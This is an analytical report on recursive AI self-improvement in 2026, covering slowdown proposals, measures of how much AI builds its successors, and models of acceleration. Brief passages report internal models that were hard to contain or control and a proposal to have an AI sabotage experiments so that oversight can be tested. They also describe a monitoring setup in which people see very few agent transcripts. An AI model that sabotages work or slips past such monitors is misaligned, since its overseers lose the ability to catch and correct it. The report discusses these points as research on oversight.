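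Other leaders have moved towards Anthropic's position. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development and independent evaluators inside companies, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have publicly supported him. Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours stronger safeguards and, where needed, a coordinated slowdown. He also thinks company policies may have to become mandatory standards.

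Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as saying that whether to go ahead with fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI proposes international standards that would include common measures of progress towards self-improvement and rules that trigger an immediate human review. InfoCom notes that OpenAI does not intend the standards as a licensing system or a requirement for approval before release. Governments could write the standards into law, but the proposal itself would not give voters a way to refuse a step.

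Even talking about a slowdown is legally risky in the United States, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for talks about testing methods, but a joint halt to training is much closer to what the law forbids.

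Some politicians want to take the decision away from companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a federal department for AI. It has not become law. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine *Reason*. That month, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, *Claims Journal* reported. Some of the same companies are also being sued for supporting a slowdown.

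A narrow ban would need a legal definition of recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's trouble with its own threshold suggests that this would be hard to write. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but participants doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line. One objected that the more concrete the line, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. A rule about timing might be easier to enforce. The same paper describes a proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. Inspectors would only have to establish when the company finished the model and when it began using it for research, and evaluators would have time to examine the model before the company used it to build the next one.

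### What human approval is worth

In 2024, a group of scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed to rule out AI that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This principle applies to every step in which one system helps build the next. Because it requires assistance as well as approval, a system that could build its successor unaided would break the rule even if it waited for a person to approve.

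Requiring approval guarantees that someone has a chance to refuse, and it makes a particular person responsible. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred to automated advice less.

But the same paper calls approval without understanding meaningless, and some people at the companies describe work heading that way. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher wrote that staff now have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has produced, although people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. Conitzer compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman system arguing that an even more capable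 one is safe.

The objection is strong when approval rests on the successor's account of itself, or on the current version's account. A leader can also refuse without following all the work, for example because the team hasn't restored the previous version in a rehearsal this month, the hidden tests have leaked, or people haven't read the answers on which two independent checkers disagreed. A person can check each of these even when nobody can follow the whole training program.

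A company can also check whether its approvals have become a formality. Chan and colleagues, whom Bodkin's team cites, propose having an AI try to sabotage experiments to see whether oversight systems detect it. Staff could test the leader in a similar way by occasionally submitting a successor with a serious fault they had planted. If the leader approves this model, which the company never intends to use, the company learns that the leader's approval does not protect against such faults.

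By November 2026 some of the people closest to these decisions wanted to refuse the next step. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" could mean a small minority of two large workforces, but these people, unlike outsiders, had seen the models. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

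Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that this wouldn't make a model safe, which is plainly right in a bootstrapped chain. A company that decides a model is too dangerous to release but lets it build its successor has still taken the next step.

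## Measuring how much of the work people still do

A company that lets a model build its successor needs to know how much of the work the model does, and the answer can vary widely with the measure. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 and wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. Both figures can be right, because the first measures how much of the work Claude was in charge of and the second measures only how much of the code it wrote.

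### One data filter counted five ways

Suppose AI agents write 900 of the 1,000 lines in a program that removes junk web pages from the next AI system's training data. People still decide what counts as junk, how much of it to remove, how to test the program, which results to believe and whether to use the program.

The job consisted of ten tasks, and agents did six of them from a short instruction. People spent 15 hours on the decisions and five hours writing their own 100 lines of code and reading the agents' 900. The agents ran for 10 hours. Without AI, people would have spent 25 hours on the code, so the whole job would have taken them 40 hours instead of 20.

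| What is counted | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 90% | 10% |
| Tasks | 60% | 40% |
| Working hours, including the agents' | 33% | 67% |
| Decisions | 0% | 100% |
| Output the team would lose without them | 50% | 100% |

The company could truthfully announce that AI wrote 90% of the filter, although people made every decision about it. The last row adds up to 150% because the work depends on both AI and people. Without AI the team would make half as many filters, and without people it would make none, so these losses can't be read as shares of the credit.

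Real projects are less clear-cut, because agents also make choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The human share of all decisions therefore depends on how many small choices the analyst counts. Pitrat's CAIA shows the same gap between writing code and deciding its content. It generated all its C code but programmed only about 15% of its modules.

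### Anthropic's counts of code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic says its method of tracing lines to their authors has gaps. Other programs also produced some of the lines not attributed to Claude, so people probably wrote much less than the remaining fifth.

The amount of code each engineer merges has risen eightfold since 2024, which also suggests that people type less than a fifth of it by hand. If they typed a fifth, the typical engineer would be merging 1.6 times as many hand-typed lines as all the lines they merged in 2024. That is hard to believe at a time when one employee hadn't written any code for about five months.

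By September, Claude's share of Anthropic's code had passed 90%, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Part of the rise may come from a change in what Anthropic counts. In the spring, its leaders already estimated 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code, and the filing refers to code contributions in general. The filing also reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Either output rose more than fivefold in one quarter, or this figure also counts something different from the earlier one.

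Counting lines of code almost certainly overstates useful work, and Anthropic says so about its reported eightfold increase in lines of code. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding could only double output. An eightfold increase therefore means that some of these assumptions are wrong or that much of the new code is worth less.

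In the version of the analysis that METR (2026) published, Kwa gives several reasons why AI code might be worth less. It may be more than twice as long for the same function. Some of it is low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Researchers may also produce code because it is fun.

Suppose that two of eight units of code have the usual value and the other six are worth a tenth as much. The eight are then worth 2.6 units in total. If the code is also twice as long as it needs to be, that falls to 1.3. Kwa thinks researchers may well have more than doubled their output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

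Figures about code also change as people repeat them. The website The State of AI discusses a version of Anthropic's figure in which "80% of our code" had become 80% of the engineers moving to agents. Anthropic had measured the share of code but had made no such claim about engineers.

### Asking the staff

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out work that people would never have started without AI. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

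The poll could therefore miss some of the benefit, but the larger risk is that people overestimate their own speedup. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a far lower, low-confidence estimate that AI helped about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast.

In informal Slack polls, staff using the newest internal model were reporting a twelvefold gain by October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

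METR's scepticism comes partly from an experiment it ran in 2025, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it made them take 19% longer.

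The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so their slowdown is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Their misjudgment is more relevant to Anthropic's polls, because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

In a follow-up by METR (2026), between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Developers who expected the most from AI were also less likely to take part. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases in which AI helps most, and METR thinks its new estimate of how much AI helps is probably too low.

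This problem will get worse as models improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them. A company could instead randomly assign each project either the newest model or the previous one. Staff would find that easier to accept, and the comparison would show how much the newest model adds over the previous one, but not the total effect of AI.

METR (2026) still uses surveys, which it considers flawed but useful. In one survey of technical workers, it asked about speed and value separately. The distinction matters because someone can make a chart in a tenth of the time even if the chart isn't worth making.

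### The work that Claude "leads"

The 26% comes from an attempt to count research work directly. Epoch AI had listed over sixty tasks involved in AI research, in six categories, and rated from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Anthropic used Epoch's scale for its own index, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels:

- At AL0, AI isn't involved.
- At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
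- At AL4, AI leads. It can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI does everything without a person, from finding the problem to putting the solution into use.

In August 2026, over 90% of Anthropic's measured research and development was at AL3 or above, and 26% was at AL4, up from under 1% in February. None was at AL5, so work that AI "leads" still involves a supervisor, and usually someone who gave the instruction.

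Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models as raters. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to judge AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. A rater that gives AI too much credit would make Claude's share too high. Missing records of human work would also inflate it, because an agent logs nearly everything it does, while a researcher may choose the next experiment over lunch and write down one line about it. The share could also be too low if a rater credits a finished job to the person named on it when an agent did most of the work.

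The share of work led by AI can also rise when people hand over nothing. Suppose people do 100 units of work in February, with almost none led by AI. In August they still do the same 100 units, and agents lead another 35 that nobody would have attempted before. AI then leads 35 of 135 units, or 26%. This is an extreme case, since Anthropic has certainly handed over some existing work, but a leader can't tell from the index alone how much of the change came from handovers and how much from extra work.

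### What models can finish on their own

A *time horizon* measures what a model can do without help. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has the model try the same tasks. The horizon is the length of task, in the time people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

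A model with a 27-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task of that length, so people can't rely on the result if it works unattended. Suppose a project consists of ten such tasks, each of which depends on the one before. The model will get through all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If each result is checked and the model retries the tasks it fails, with the same 50% chance each time, it needs about 20 attempts in total. People may have little to do if a program does the checking, but if only a researcher can recognise a good result, that researcher has to read about 20 results.

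METR's tasks also come with a goal that somebody else has chosen, so time horizons don't measure the work of choosing what to do. They show how much execution a leader could hand over to AI, which may be more or less than the company has actually handed over.

### More code than software

The choice of measure matters more because extra code hasn't led to equally large gains in finished products. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. With a 180% increase, developers did more than twice as much coding per release as before.

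Some of the extra activity may have made each release bigger or better, which a count of releases would miss. Still, the weak growth in downloads suggests that users didn't notice much improvement. Ordinary software firms differ from AI laboratories, but Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between activity and results. Its code per engineer rose 45-fold, while METR estimates that the progress of Anthropic's models roughly doubled in speed.

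### Taking the AI away

A leader would most like to know how much progress the company would lose without AI. METR came closest to answering this during an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its findings at length. The team saw benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of computing power and code, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff.

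METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would fall to about 1.2, so Anthropic would lose about 38% of its current pace. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true pace as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, which would make the loss 18% or 53%. These are rough estimates, and counting any help AI already gave before October 2025 would make the loss larger. They also rely on benchmarks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved.

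Anthropic's own judgment is compatible with this. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If so, losing AI would reduce the speed of its research by less than half. Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

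Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up research and said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

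A small human share of the work doesn't guarantee a large contribution from AI. Burtsev (2026) points out in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that a nearly autonomous process can waste most of its output if the results fail their checks or never reach the successor. A process with many people in it can still make good use of what AI produces if they review and adopt it efficiently.

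### What companies could report

Other developers' figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI has published how often its agents succeed at research tasks, but an agent that succeeds at half of its tasks could be doing 5% of the company's research or 50%. Google's 1% saving in Gemini's training time is a real effect on a successor, but it covers only one system's effect on one part of the work of building it.

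Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company report how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how it divides its computing power. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic will publish its own figures regularly.

Another measure is how much of the agents' work people review. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an automatic monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards. Each week it flagged about 100,000, or one or two in every 1,000, and passed about 50 of those to people. People therefore saw roughly one in every one to two million transcripts this way, although engineers also read some of their own agents' work.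 A reader who knew only that Claude led 26% of the research would expect people to review much more of it.

astrangeattractor's *Measuring AI R&D Automation* summarises a broader proposal, which includes tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital, such as chips, compared with labour. Time records are useful because they don't grow when an agent writes longer code. The budget is more ambiguous, since a company that doubles its spending on chips may be replacing researchers or just training a bigger model. The proposal accepts that no single measure is enough, and that companies may have to share some of them only with governments or auditors.

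### Testing the claim that "AI built this model"

A reader who meets this claim can ask five questions:

1. *What does the figure count, and what is the total?* "90% of the code" leaves out the training data, the tests and the choice of goal.
2. *Who chose what to improve, and who wrote the tests?* If people did either for this successor, the step needed them, however little they typed. A general goal that they set once, at the start of the chain, is a weaker form of help.
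3. *How many attempts were there, and who picked the winner?* If staff threw away 19 successors and kept the twentieth, they supplied much of the judgment.
4. *What did people do between the start of the work and the moment the successor took over?* The answer should be a complete log that includes restarts, repairs and approvals.
5. *Who decided that the successor was good enough to build the next version?* A person who could have refused, and had grounds to, was doing part of the work.

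A log with no human actions may still come from one lucky run among many. A trial that the company announces in advance, with outside evaluators present from the start, would be better evidence. Staff would leave the system to choose an improvement, make the successor, check it and put it to work on the next version. The evaluators would confirm that nobody had stepped in and that the successor beat the old version on tests neither system had seen.

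CAIA would fail this test because, although it ran unattended for long periods, Pitrat made the resulting changes himself. Claude would also fail, based on Anthropic's figures for August 2026, in which none of the measured work was at AL5.

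## Estimating whether each step comes faster than the last

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps less than people expect, because the rest takes as long as before. The same arithmetic, now called Amdahl's law, applies when AI takes over part of the work on a successor. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest goes at its usual speed, then

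speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose building a successor used to take 100 days, and AI can now do 80 of those days' work ten times faster, in 8 days. People still need 20 days for their part, so the job takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 20 days would remain, so the speedup can never exceed 5 times.

| AI's share of the work | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
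|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The last human tasks therefore come to determine the pace. In the 28-day job, people's work is a fifth of the original total but takes 71% of the time. Making the AI ten times faster again would cut the job to 21 days, while giving it half of the remaining human work at its current speed would cut the job to 19.

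Judgment is likely to be among those last tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models' judgment in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), the update that found 27-hour time horizons. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

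Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of jobs done one after another, but a company can change the list. It can hire more people for the slow part, or run 50 cheap experiments instead of waiting for an expert to pick the best one. The company's speedup may therefore exceed 5, which is the limit for the old way of working. However, the slow part also includes time when nobody is working, such as weeks spent waiting for a training run.

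### Endless cycles in five years

In a chain, each successor may also shorten the next cycle, the time from one step to the next. If the first cycle takes 12 months and every later one takes 80% as long as the one before, the total time for endless cycles is

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

Mathematically, the chain would produce infinitely many versions in five years. But the fiftieth cycle would last about nine minutes, and nobody can train, test and approve a large model that quickly.

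If training, testing and the leader's approval take at least three months per cycle, however good the AI becomes, the cycles shrink as before until the eighth. From then on, each takes three months.

| Cycle | Length with no minimum | Finished by month | Length with a 3-month minimum | Finished by month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 months | 12 |
| 5 | 4.9 months | 40.3 | 4.9 months | 40.3 |
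| 8 | 2.5 months | 49.9 | 3 months | 50.4 |
| 20 | 5 days | 59.3 | 3 months | 86.4 |
| 50 | 9 minutes | Just under 60 | 3 months | 176.4 |

With the minimum, the chain has finished 11 cycles by month 60. A one-day minimum would allow many more, but still a finite number. Progress could be very fast even with a minimum. If each version were twice as good at research as the last, three-month cycles would make them 16 times as good each year.

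The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) proves a general version of this result in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In his model, ability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the lengths of the cycles, which he calls *generation times*, add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the nth cycle takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the cycles shrink toward zero, but their total length still grows without limit. If every cycle takes the same time, there is no such date, even if each cycle squares the system's ability.

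Ord takes his example of a chain that meets both conditions from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. AI systems do research on making computers faster, including the ones they run on. They take two years to double the speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and the series ends after four years. Ord objects that each doubling of chip speed has needed more labour and money than the last, and that factories need time to produce a new generation of chips.

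He thinks another course is quite plausible. In it, ability first grows at the steady percentage rate that human researchers can sustain. The rate then climbs as AI shortens the cycle, and levels off much higher once the cycle can't get shorter. Finally, growth slows as the methods or the hardware approach their limits.

The length of the shortest possible cycle depends on what the system is improving. An agent can rewrite the program around a model in seconds, a better method of pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord expects the very short cycles to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same.

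### When one improvement speeds up the next

Cycles get shorter only if better AI helps research more than the growing difficulty of the problems holds it back. Burtsev turns this into a condition with three quantities:

- *a*, the rise in research productivity that a small gain in AI's research ability would bring if all of its work could be used;
- χ (chi), the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training and reaches the successor;
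- σ (sigma), the amount by which the same gain makes the next improvement harder, because the easier ones are gone.

A small gain in ability, Δx, raises the speed of progress by a fraction χaΔx and lowers it by σΔx. The net change is (χa − σ)Δx, which is positive when

R = χa/σ > 1.

Suppose a one-point gain could make later research 3% more productive, but half of the AI's contributions fail their tests or never get used, so the real benefit is 1.5%. If the next improvement has meanwhile become 2% harder, R is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and progress slows down. With the same AI, the company could improve its testing and review so that 80% of the benefit gets through. The real benefit would then rise to 2.4% and R to 1.2, and progress would speed up.

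The ratio R doesn't include the number of staff or chips. In Burtsev's simplest model, doubling both makes progress faster at every point but doesn't change whether each step comes faster than the last. A rich company can therefore move quickly with R below 1, and progress at a small company can look ordinary even when R is above 1.

Delay also limits the effect. If an improvement takes half a year to help with further research, an extra gain can grow at most R-fold in that half year, no matter how much research the company does. If R is 1.2, the gain can grow by at most 44% a year.

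Improvements also move between companies. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither would speed up alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. A leader who measures only the feedback within one company could miss this speedup.

Burtsev and Ord consider different thresholds. Burtsev measures ability on a logarithmic scale, so an R above 1 means that the percentage rate of improvement is rising. Ord shows that this is a much weaker condition than ability becoming infinite by some date. If a system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, its ability would still be finite on every date. Burtsev expects σ to rise as the current methods approach their limit. R would then fall below 1 again, unless somebody found a new method that moved the limit.

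### What would fix the numbers

Burtsev shows how much the timing depends on quantities that nobody has measured. He marks two points on his scale, one for human-level AI and one far above it, and chooses the other numbers so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050 without feedback. Getting from the first point to the second without feedback would take 72 years. With *a* at 0.5, it would take 53 years, even though R never reaches 1. With *a* at 15, it would take less than six months. He offers these figures to illustrate the mechanism. They would make poor forecasts because no data rule out either value of *a*.

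A company could start to narrow down these quantities. For *a*, it could randomly assign people the newest model or the previous one and compare how much useful research they produce. For χ, it could list the improvements its agents proposed and check how many ended up in the successor. σ is harder to estimate because better AI makes it harder to see how much more difficult the research is becoming. The company could give an old model the same research budget at several stages of the chain and see how much less it achieves each time. Records of when each version was ready and when it began to help would give the delay. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, at least for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

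Whether a chart shows acceleration also depends on its scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. Each equal gain in Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor, so those odds have grown exponentially. The condition for a runaway to infinity is the same on both scales, but growth can be faster than exponential on one and not on the other. It is therefore better to choose the scale before seeing the results.

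### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), uses *crossover* to mean the point beyond which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it. Crossover is separate from acceleration, although people often assume that progress takes off at this point.

A chain can cross over without accelerating. AI might do 90% of the work while each improvement gets so much harder that successive cycles take 10, 11 and then 12 months. A chain can also accelerate before crossover, if people still direct all the research and better tools make them faster every year. More money for staff and chips can speed up a chain even if AI contributes nothing.

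By METR's rough estimates, Anthropic has accelerated without clearly reaching the crossover. Its pace has nearly doubled, but it would probably keep more than half of its current pace without AI. However, the range around that estimate extends to just under half, and Bostrom's definition doesn't specify whether an experiment counts as the person's action or the agent's when the person chooses it and the agent carries it out.

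### One year of faster progress

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been roughly twice as fast in the year since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. This is good evidence that the pace changed, but weaker evidence that each step now comes faster than the last, because a single jump to a new, steady pace could produce the same average.

The size of the change is also uncertain. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers gives a figure of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

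METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look better than it was. Infobae adds that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the investigation.

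### What forecasters made of it

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, responded to METR's report within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They all now think this will likely happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

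Their main evidence is METR's estimate, from which they calculate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. They then extended several trends:

| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgment, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
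| Staff estimates of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speedup that comes with each point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, using only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

These methods give fairly similar results, but they aren't independent. Most rely on one company's recent data, including the staff estimates that METR distrusts. The February date comes from the same model that had given the 1.7 such a low probability, and Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out why it was wrong. When they also required the model to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, its dates moved later. Most of the simpler extrapolations, though, leave out any further acceleration, so their dates could be too late.

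The group's dates have moved a lot. At the start of the year, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a date of "around 2030", with superintelligence expected in 2034, The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight change. These forecasts concern different milestones, and forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a forecast that can move this far in one report might do so again in the next.

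Others who take the same evidence seriously expect a slower pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people are overreacting. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even people who fear an AI takeover mostly think such dangers are years rather than months away.

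The technology writer Ramez Naam objects to the method in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that forecasters rely on tidy benchmark tasks, while records of real work at OpenAI and Google show much slower gains. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This is a serious point against extending benchmark trends, but it covers only four months, and staff may have begun to delegate harder work during that time. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail, so his argument applies less directly to METR's estimate.

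### What researchers said in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and spoke with 25. Bodkin and colleagues cite these 25 researchers' doubts about red lines. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The 14 main questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether the process would reinforce itself, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were.

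Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up programmers, then takes on parts of research, and finally runs the whole cycle. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One professor saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a PhD student's work, since much of it is a search through possible settings. A PhD student replied, in effect, that nobody can recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, so a system can't easily learn to produce one.

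Fifteen people distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, and models were also weak at this in METR's judgment tests.

The researchers weren't a random sample, and ten came through personal contacts or recommendations. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, and the companies have a financial reason to sound optimistic. The company researchers may also have seen more. One of them planned on time horizons doubling every four months and thought they would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings, which would be roughly April 2027. METR's 27 hours in November 2026 is slightly ahead of that schedule, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

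### Whether chips and experiments will hold the pace down

Interviewees named computing power as a possible limit in eleven of the interviews, and data in five. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on chips, and better algorithms let the same computing do about 3 times as much. Together these factors multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which the researchers round down to 10.

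If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress and changed nothing else, the factor for algorithms would rise from 3 to 9 and the total from about 11 to 34. Overall progress would be only about 1.45 times as fast, because chips and spending would grow no faster than before. If spending then stopped growing, the total would fall to 13.5, barely above where it started, so the faster algorithmic progress would roughly offset the halt in spending growth.

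The limit could be tighter, because algorithmic research also uses chips. If the company can run only 20 large experiments at a time, a thousand agents with good ideas still have to wait. Burtsev adds that a company could discover how to build a more capable system before it has the chips and electricity to run it. Feedback in the research could then be strong even while the lack of a data centre delays the successor.

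Agents can work around a shortage of chips by testing ideas on smaller models, stopping bad experiments early and getting more out of existing chips, as AlphaEvolve has done for Google. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so progress can speed up for a while without faster compute growth. But getting more from each experiment takes research judgment, and small trials can mislead. Anthropic found that a method that worked on small models gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

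Physical experiments are slower than those run on computers. One interviewee pointed out that confirming a new drug can take months or years of laboratory work. Such delays affect new chips, factories and power stations more than training methods, which researchers can test entirely on computers. Software could therefore improve quickly for some time before physical construction limited the rate of progress.

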